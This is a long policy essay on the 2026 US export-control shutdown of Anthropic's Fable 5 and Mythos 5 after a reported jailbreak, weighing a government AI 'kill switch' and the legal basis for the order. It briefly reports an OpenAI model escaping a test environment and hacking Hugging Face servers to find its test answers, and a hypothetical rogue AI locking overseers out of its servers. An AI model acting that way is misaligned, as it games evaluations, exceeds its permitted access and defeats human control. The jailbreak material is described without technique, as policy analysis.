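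The Center for American Progress is more accommodating. It accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a power to restrict a model temporarily. In its view, officials facing a real emergency can act before Congress votes, but they should disclose what they did and let a court review it. The more careful defenders of executive discretion take a similar position.

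Once in force, a statute need not make the government slow. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review in which the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had already run on the model. A temporary order could follow, with a full written decision within thirty days. Seventy-two hours is still about three times as long as officials reportedly took in June between Amazon's discovery and the order. A review that fast would require a stronger agency than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body, which by Rasser's count has roughly thirty staff.

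Delay is a bigger problem for MIRI's plan, which needs China's cooperation as well as Congress's. MIRI responds that political will often appears suddenly, after a crisis or near miss, and that governments should build the off switch beforehand because the work could take years. They could start with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This order is sensible, but MIRI also warns that a catastrophe may come without any warning shot, in which case governments may not be persuaded to act until it is too late to prevent it.

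The other objection is that legislators will choose the wrong threshold. Amodei learned from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that, with a fixed list, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's policy. Thresholds based on computation also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ball expects this to happen with Mythos within months.

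Congress could write the law on the assumption that parts of it will prove wrong. The main frontier-model provisions in a House draft from June would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, which would avoid much of the problem because a company could not escape oversight by training a dangerous model cheaply.

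Letting an agency adjust the thresholds gives officials back some of the discretion the statute was meant to limit. The risk of abuse is smaller if the agency can change a threshold only in public and for every developer at once. An official who wanted to punish one company would then have to impose the same rule on its competitors.

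## The case against giving government this power

Even a fair procedure leaves someone in government able to switch a model off. Some critics think no official should have that power, though few say so without exception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a statute to limit what officials can do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, accepts that serious cyber risks may justify some rules. But their arguments, together with those of security researchers and of businesses that lost access to Fable 5, amount to a case against the power itself, however Congress words the law.

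### Punishing a disfavoured company

An official who can stop a company's product can also use that power to punish the company. Cato raised this objection to President Trump's June 2 executive order on voluntary testing. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño 2026) argues that an agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough would probably "punish politically disfavored companies". Londoño says that even the Food and Drug Administration, with its long-established procedures, can impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons.

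Londoño reads the export order as a warning to companies that skip the voluntary tests. But Anthropic says officials had already tested and approved Fable 5. If so, cooperating did not protect the company.

A statute can require officials to explain an order, but they may get what they want without issuing one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. Even if the first concessions serve the public, later ones might not. A company waiting to release a model has a strong incentive to agree without objecting publicly.

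Critics also cite evidence of officials' hostility towards Anthropic. In June the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief supporting the company against the Pentagon, joined by EFF, Cato and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition. The brief quotes Hegseth's promise of a "more patriotic" service and Michael's remark that Amodei "is a liar and has a God-complex". It compares the treatment of Anthropic with the administration's sanctions on Harvard, which the administration announced as a warning to all universities. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), another Cato analysis, argues that if officials believed their own reasons for the June order, they should have written to Anthropic's rivals too.

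But officials did all this without a shutdown law, using existing procurement and export powers that they would keep if Congress refused to pass a new statute. The Cato Institute recognizes this in its commentary on a House AI bill, and wants Congress to restrict all the executive powers that officials could use against AI developers, including export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations. That is a much larger project than voting down one bill, and some of those powers have uses that few people would give up, such as keeping advanced chips from foreign armies.

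### Models and the First Amendment

People use models to read, write and argue, so a shutdown stops much lawful expression along with whatever worried officials. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, bases its argument for First Amendment protection on the right to receive information, whatever its source, and on editorial control, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social-media platforms. Barthold argues that an AI company exercises editorial control when it selects training data and shapes a model's safeguards.

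FIRE applies the second doctrine to Claude. It argues that because Anthropic writes principles for the model and trains it to follow them, the government cannot order the company to remove safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper which articles to print. EFF has made a related argument since the 1990s, when it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish the principle that code is speech.

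The editorial argument applies more strongly to the Pentagon's demands than to a shutdown, because an order to remove a safeguard makes a company produce something it objects to and a shutdown does not. A shutdown does more damage to users' right to receive information, because it cuts off all of the model's output.

No appeals court has decided whether a model's output is speech. Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks much of it is. But he reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question, in a case concerning the chatbot company Character.AI, was "not prepared" to say so. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the judge let the company assert its users' rights, but the parties settled in January 2026 and no higher court reviewed the question.

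Even if a model's output is speech, a security law may restrict it. FIRE cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that judges apply a demanding test to such laws. But the government won that case and kept its ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups.

Officials can also influence what a model will say without shutting it down. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with stricter cybersecurity filters, which the Commerce Department had reviewed in private. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, by SpeechMap, compares this with the old practice of licensing printing presses, which left everyone free to speak but controlled the means of reaching a large audience. SpeechMap, a project that tests which requests models refuse, found changes in only a small fraction of Fable 5's answers.

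The essay's main concern is that outsiders cannot tell which limits Anthropic chose and which the government required. Users would see the same refusals whether the company kept its biology filters because officials insisted or because it wanted them anyway. This uncertainty makes a government-required restriction very hard to challenge in court. The essay, which its author drafted with Claude's help, calls for the government to disclose such demands but leaves open whether the filters should exist.

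### Attackers and defenders

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the means to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the government order them to do so. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, calls this shutdown capability a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and attackers then try to exploit. The writer had already criticized a similar proposal for computer chips.

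The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing that the government could decrypt them. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorized people exploit the same access. The writer concedes that the comparison with a shutdown switch is imperfect, because the switch puts the availability of a service at risk rather than the secrecy of messages. An outage could still do great harm once banks, power grids and water systems run on AI agents.

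*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a 2026 Washington Examiner article, argues that a switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without fixing the problem its supporters fear. The article describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, though someone could still cut the power. The article's authors describe themselves as lawyers and technologists. The International Center for Law & Economics lists the article as an affiliate's work, and one of the center's scholars has praised the June 2 executive order for not turning frontier AI into a licensed industry.

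The Clipper comparison is weaker than it looks because Clipper gave the government its own means of access, while Lieu and Moran's bill would leave the switch with the developer. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without such a law, so an intruder who reached those controls might already be able to do so. A mandate would add a serious new risk if it required developers to build access to customers' systems they cannot now reach, or let officials operate the switch themselves.

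A more immediate complaint from security researchers was that the June order took a useful tool away from defenders. Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organizations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had privately shown her an outside paper on getting round Fable 5's safeguards. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the paper described routine defensive work: finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fix. She argued that Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at defence, and that attackers could turn to foreign models not covered by American export controls.

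Moussouris had dealt with a similar problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, adopted limits on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered incident response and reporting software flaws. She spent years in the US expert group that eventually won exemptions for defenders.

More than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the June controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and now an executive at the technology company Corridor, led the group. According to SC Media, the signatories called models like Mythos "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that they included academics and people from Adobe, Nvidia and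 Zoom. Many of them use these tools at work, so they have both expertise and an interest in keeping access.

There is some tension in their argument, because if other models can do the same work, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also have switched. Organizations with access to Mythos itself lost more. Just Security reported that many close American allies were already relying on it to find weaknesses in critical systems. Moussouris wanted access restored for the public and for participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. An order that exempted vetted defenders from the start would have avoided part of the harm she described.

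### Customers and investors

Companies that build products on a model need to know it will still be available next month. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the government on June 23 over losing access to Fable 5. In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, which it called "integral" to its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

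The law firm Steptoe advised its readers not to let critical work depend on a single model. Foreign governments have the same worry on a larger scale. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the shutdown, "It is never a good idea to have one option." The European Union had already begun trying to depend less on foreign technology. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider. He thought Chinese models could serve as a back-up for some uses.

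A standing power could also cost companies money even if officials never used it to withdraw a product. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that opposes government approval before release, notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, while AI developers often measure a model's development in months. This objection applies to compulsory approval but not to a power officials could use only in emergencies.

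There is less evidence that the June order frightened investors away. Fortune (2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, who said there was certainly regulatory risk and that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. Investors who had already allowed for that risk would have had little reason to change their plans.

### What the critics would do instead

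Most of the critics' alternatives leave the model running and focus on the people who misuse it or the systems they attack. Police and prosecutors can pursue hackers under existing criminal law. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the June 2 order also told agencies to prioritize criminal enforcement against AI-enabled cyberattacks. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) explains that courts can make developers pay for some kinds of harm even if the First Amendment protects much of what their models produce.

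Buyers can protect themselves too. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and it could do this without stopping anyone else from using them. FIRE accepts that the government can generally choose its suppliers, unless it is punishing speech. TechTarget reports that some companies already write shutdown provisions into their contracts with AI vendors. These companies evidently see some value in being able to shut a system down, at least when the customer has a say in the decision.

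The security researchers would focus mainly on repairing software faster, using the best models available. The CyberScoop article also favours stronger security requirements, clearer liability rules and compulsory testing by teams that try to break a system.

Lieu (2026) answers in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* that the country needs a way to stop a dangerous model before it does damage. He describes an OpenAI model that escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to its test. No one had told it to attack anyone. Criminal law is a poor deterrent when nobody intends a crime, and a lawsuit can only compensate victims afterwards, if the company can afford it. Lieu points out that federal agencies already order contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. Without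 a procedure for AI, he argues, officials will improvise in an emergency, as they did in June.

This is a strong argument against relying on prosecutions and lawsuits alone. It is weaker against testing and patching, which can prevent harm. But patching software does not stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon, and a hospital's choice of supplier does not protect it from an attacker using a different model. For dangers like these, the government may need some way to stop a model. The critics' concerns about speech, defenders and customers would then be reasons to keep an order narrow and give notice where possible, and the backdoor objection would be a reason to keep the controls out of officials' hands.

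The risk of abuse is hard to reduce. A developer whose model was attacking other companies' servers would usually want to stop it, so the government would need to compel the company mainly when it disputed the danger. In those cases, it could be hard to tell an official acting on a grudge from one acting on good intelligence. Lieu's bill would have the secretary of homeland security consult the director of national intelligence and the Commerce Department before giving an order, but all of them answer to the same president. A judge could check the order independently, but a full hearing might take longer than an emergency allows.

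## How the June 2026 order was decided and withdrawn in eighteen days

No judge ruled on the June order before the Commerce Department withdrew it. The public record consists mainly of three letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, two statements by Anthropic, and accounts that officials and people close to the company gave to reporters, mostly anonymously. These sources give the same dates but differ on how dangerous the problem was and how Anthropic responded to it.

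### Before the release

Relations between Anthropic and the administration had begun to sour before Fable 5 went on sale. In April, Anthropic gave its earlier Mythos model to twelve US technology and financial companies through Project Glasswing, then to about forty more US software companies, after consulting security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later sent the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about fifty more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

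The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before it used them. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said it cut off the telecommunications company's access without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, the government was already considering export controls when Amazon warned it.

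### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own teams had together spent thousands of hours before the release trying to bypass Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. At the launch, the company warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

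Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the safeguards that week, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. It isn't clear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

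On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Anthropic's account includes a 90-minute deadline, while the White House's includes hours of begging. Both could be true if the calls continued after the deadline.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Lutnick then called Amodei at Trump's direction and told him a letter was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realized that Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called back that night. Lutnick told him that was the goal. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

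That reply, if the official reported it accurately, suggests that Lutnick intended the order to shut out Americans as well as foreigners. In the text that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg, he required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", but did not forbid Americans to use the models. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

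Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding.

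### The talks and the two later letters

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security specialists think no developer can yet build. On Wednesday, Amodei and Trump attended the same discussion at the G7 summit in France. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a way to judge the severity of future jailbreaks.

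A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers first tried to show that they had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found their changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies gradually approved the new changes.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees without a licence, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if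 circumstances changed.

Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials could check who would receive it, whereas anyone could buy access to Fable.

The third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, and to work with the government on standards for its models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was back only at approved American organizations. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners.

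Anthropic gave the fullest public account of what had changed. It had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It would tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, give them computing power for testing and research, and assign staff to joint projects. It would also work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

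The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that the exact terms Anthropic had accepted remained undisclosed. The June 30 letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls, so Anthropic could not know exactly what would cause it to lose its models again. Nor did the letter guarantee the company notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happened.

### Two accounts of the danger

According to the government, the jailbreak made a weapon available to the public. Rozenshtein reported that Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has not published the results of its own tests.

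Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, three other models found the same flaws: its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests were fair, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

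Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentioned only that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws. Its June 30 account also mentioned the code demonstrating an attack. The second account does not contradict the first, but the difference shows why an outsider would want to read Amazon's report rather than rely on Anthropic's summary.

Anthropic has proposed four questions for judging a jailbreak, and they help to locate the disagreement:

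- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

Anthropic and officials disagree most clearly on the first two questions. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere and worked only for a narrow task. Officials say it gave users the full range of Mythos's abilities. A third party could test these claims by running the jailbreak on Fable 5 with its original safeguards, then trying to do the same work with other models. The unconfirmed suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak bears on the last question because, if correct, it would mean that others could find the jailbreak.

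Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would count against the order, since the earlier safeguards had alarmed officials. But according to the official cited by Axios, CAISI also rejected Anthropic's first fixes. Perhaps the safeguards were strong overall but weak at the one point Amazon had found. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results.

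The public evidence favours Anthropic, but mostly because Anthropic has published more of it. Moussouris, who read the outside paper, supports the company's description. The government holds the evidence that could show that description to be wrong.

### Who decided, and under what pressure

Trump, Lutnick and Bessent were the main decision-makers. Trump told Lutnick to make the call, Lutnick signed the order, and Bessent received Amazon's warning and pressed Amodei to act on it. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global reported him saying that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications.

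Many more people took part once the models were offline. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House science office, the NSA and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, joined the discussions. The government had imposed the control about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, but removing it took two and a half weeks and the approval of several agencies. One source told Axios that the government had involved far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally require.

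Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, and the order restored his standing. A senior official said of him afterwards, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." Lutnick benefited from being seen to act firmly, but any claim that this influenced his decision would be a guess.

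Officials were irritated with Anthropic. One told Axios that colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance, and complained, "They screwed us". The administration also disliked Anthropic's choice of an outside security expert, whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not prevent every jailbreak, a better attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said, "our hands were tied".

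The documented complaints are mostly about how Anthropic behaved and talked to officials that week, which is different from a plan to punish it for its politics. But officials who already distrust a company are more likely to read a technical disagreement as defiance. The administration official who spoke to Axios accused Anthropic of releasing the model despite knowing that a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had said at launch that one could happen, because it thinks this is true of every model.

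Industry and allies objected quickly. The security specialists' open letter had more than eighty signatures by June 14. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. At the G7, Lutnick led meetings about giving other countries more access to advanced models. But the June 26 letter helped only American institutions and the foreign nationals who worked for them or for Anthropic, so allied pressure does not explain it well. That pressure may have mattered more on June 30, when foreign customers regained access to Fable 5.

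Anthropic was under heavy financial pressure to settle. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it was preparing to go public, and its rivals were still selling their best models. It would probably have made concessions even if it thought the officials were wrong, so its concessions are weak evidence that the danger was real. Rozenshtein thought the government also had a financial reason to settle, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, though officials did not give this reason themselves.

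The administration may have had the November 2026 midterm elections in mind, but nothing in Trump's June 18 interview with Axios shows it. In the transcript (Senate Democrats, 2026), the interviewer mentions the midterms and Trump's poll numbers only after the conversation has moved on from AI, and neither man connects the elections with Anthropic.

### Official judgements from February to October

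In the same interview, when asked whether he had the power and the inclination to shut Anthropic down, Trump answered, "Well, I don't wanna do that", and said that the United States was beating China in AI. In September, Lutnick introduced Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, to G20 ministers. Lutnick said the administration now trusted the company, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Later that month, Trump planned to have dinner with Amodei, according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026). The Pentagon's view of Anthropic changed much less.

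| Date (2026) | Who | Judgement or action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Secretary of War Hegseth | Warns that he may use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic | Axios |
| Late February | President Trump | Tells federal agencies to stop using its models | Herrera and Nolan |
| March | Pentagon | Labels it an unacceptable supply-chain risk | Frenkel and Swanson |
| March 26 | Judge Lin | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban and Hegseth's designation | Court order |
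| About the start of June | White House | Threatens export controls over a foreign company's access to Mythos, by its own account | Axios |
| Before June 9 | US government | Approves the release of Fable 5, according to Anthropic | Axios |
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Sees a risk that foreign military intelligence could use the models | Dawn |
| June 13–14 | White House adviser Sacks | Calls the problem serious but easy to resolve | Herrera and Nolan |
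| June 14 | Senior administration official | Accuses Anthropic of "recklessness" | Fox Business |
| By June 15 | Hegseth | Says "every passing day" proves the Pentagon was right to expel it | Rozenshtein |
| June 18 | Trump | A threat? "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe"; does not want to shut it down | Senate Democrats |
| June 26 | Lutnick | Sees "significant progress" and lets trusted partners use Mythos 5 | Axios |
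| June 30 | Lutnick | Withdraws the controls on both models | Fox Business |
| July | BIS head Kessler | Says the government still has "tools at our disposal" to limit models | S&P Global |
| August | Judge Lin | Rules that the Pentagon's blacklisting violated Anthropic's constitutional rights | Axios |
| September 1 | Lutnick | "We trust Anthropic" | Axios |
| Later in September | D.C. Circuit | Rejects Anthropic's challenge to the other Pentagon designation | Court opinion |
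| September 27 | Trump | Plans to dine with Amodei | ABC News |
| October | Pentagon technology chief Michael | Calls export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line | Stan |

None of the officials in the table proposed closing the company.

### Evidence, bargaining or politics

The first reversal, from the reported approval of Fable 5 to the order against it, took three days. Amazon's report was new evidence and may explain the change by itself. But officials had already threatened export controls once, and the NSA was reportedly asking for them before the release, so earlier distrust may also have contributed. The records of the government's own testing would help show which mattered more. If its testers had found similar narrow jailbreaks before June 9 and approved the model anyway, Amazon's report added little, and distrust becomes a more likely explanation. If the technique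 in the report was much worse than anything they had seen, the order was more likely a response to the new evidence.

Trump changed his mind before Anthropic had satisfied the government's testers. He said on June 18 that the company was no longer a threat, although the controls were still in place and the talks had recently stalled. He praised Amodei personally and said that Amodei had responded quickly because of the "tremendous liability", adding that people go to prison for such things. So he seems to have been judging whether Amodei would cooperate, not whether Fable 5 had become safer.

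Bargaining probably explains most of the June 26 letter. The new classifier was for Fable 5, so it is unlikely to have been the reason for restoring Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. The letter changed who controlled the list of recipients. In the spring, Anthropic had added about fifty organizations and told officials afterwards, but now Lutnick approved the names and could remove any of them. The bargaining explanation is an inference from the letter's terms, and officials may also have received evidence about the security of the approved institutions. One could check by comparing the new list with Anthropic's earlier ones to see whether officials had left out only foreign organizations or had also rejected American ones, and why.

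Evidence and bargaining both seem to have contributed to the withdrawal on June 30. CAISI and the NSA rejected the first fixes, which they would have had little reason to do if officials had wanted only a show of obedience. But the government reportedly began by asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass and settled for a classifier that reliably blocks one technique, along with a set of promises, which suggests bargaining. The next serious jailbreak would be a good test of which mattered more. If another developer's model had the same weakness and officials accepted the same repair without asking for similar promises, that would suggest the repair was what mattered. If they reimposed controls on Anthropic for breaking a promise, though its model had become no more dangerous, the promises would look more important.

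Lutnick sent the June 12 letter to Amodei but addressed the later ones to Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around Amodei, whom the administration disliked. Axios's sources give a simpler reason, that Brown had the technical knowledge to go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists, and say Amodei never stepped aside. Both explanations may be partly right, since Axios credited Brown in September with helping to repair the relationship.

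In September, Lutnick explained trusting Anthropic by saying, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have been referring to security work, but "back on the right side" describes loyalty or cooperation more than the safety of a model. At the G20 meeting the next day, Brown praised Trump's recent post about data centres.

The Pentagon was still defending one of its designations in court at the time. The two departments' positions could be compatible, because Commerce was concerned with who could obtain the models and the Pentagon with whether it could rely on the supplier. Whether the government considers Anthropic a threat therefore depends on the department.

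## Whether export-control law covers access to an AI model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the June order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

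Both provisions control exports, reexports (moving an item from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce therefore had to show both that Fable 5 was dangerous and that using a model over the internet is an export, which it had never claimed before.

Lutnick gave the order in an "is informed" letter, which BIS normally uses much more narrowly. According to Just Security, such a letter usually requires a licence for dealings with specific buyers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and BIS often follows it with public restrictions.

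The June letter covered foreign persons anywhere. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it required a licence to send a model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, but exporters use that portal for individual transactions, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public. The licence requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

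### Weights and answers as "technology"

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item, and the EAR use the word "required" instead. The plans for a missile's guidance system clearly qualify. An AI model is harder to fit under the definition because Commerce has to identify the other item that the model is information for, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name one. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but it has included the word since at least 1996, when it could not have referred to anything like Fable.

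The government's case is strongest for model weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". BIS had already treated some weights as technology in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. BIS gave these weights their own entry on its control list, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology.

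The Diffusion Rule also tried to cover cloud computing. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed renting certain computing services to Chinese developers would lead to an unauthorized export of controlled weights. It assumed that customers who trained a powerful model on rented chips would eventually transfer the weights to their own country. So even this rule did not treat remote use itself as an export.

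In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When the June order was issued, the only entry written for model weights was still in the regulations but was not being enforced, and Lutnick did not rely on it.

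He didn't need a listed entry to control the weights, because the military-intelligence rule applies to any item subject to the EAR. Items in the United States are generally subject to the EAR unless the regulations specifically exclude them. BIS could have required a licence before Anthropic sent Fable's weights to Beijing, but Anthropic was not sending them anywhere.

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might be technology too. If Fable explained to a user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could be information necessary to develop the tool. This theory matches officials' worry about what attackers could get the model to write. It also makes release easy to prove, because the user receives the answer.

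This argument supports a much narrower order, because most of what people ask a model to write, such as a summary of an apartment lease, is not information for building a cyberweapon. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models themselves and did not mention their outputs. Mayer Brown still thinks one could read the letter narrowly, as an attempt to control the models' offensive abilities rather than AI models in general.

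If the government stopped all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, it would have to argue that it could not stop those answers separately. Rozenshtein thinks this depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, so the disputed facts about the jailbreak also matter to the legal question. If the jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, as officials say, nobody could predict which answers would contain an attack. If it worked only for one narrow task, Commerce could have required a licence only for help with that task.

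### Whether a reply releases the model

A user who prompts Fable receives text, not the model's weights or source code. To call this an export of the model, the Commerce Department has to argue that the exchange sends or releases the model.

In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a "release", and that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay applies the same reasoning to Fable and concludes that treating a prompt and its reply as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

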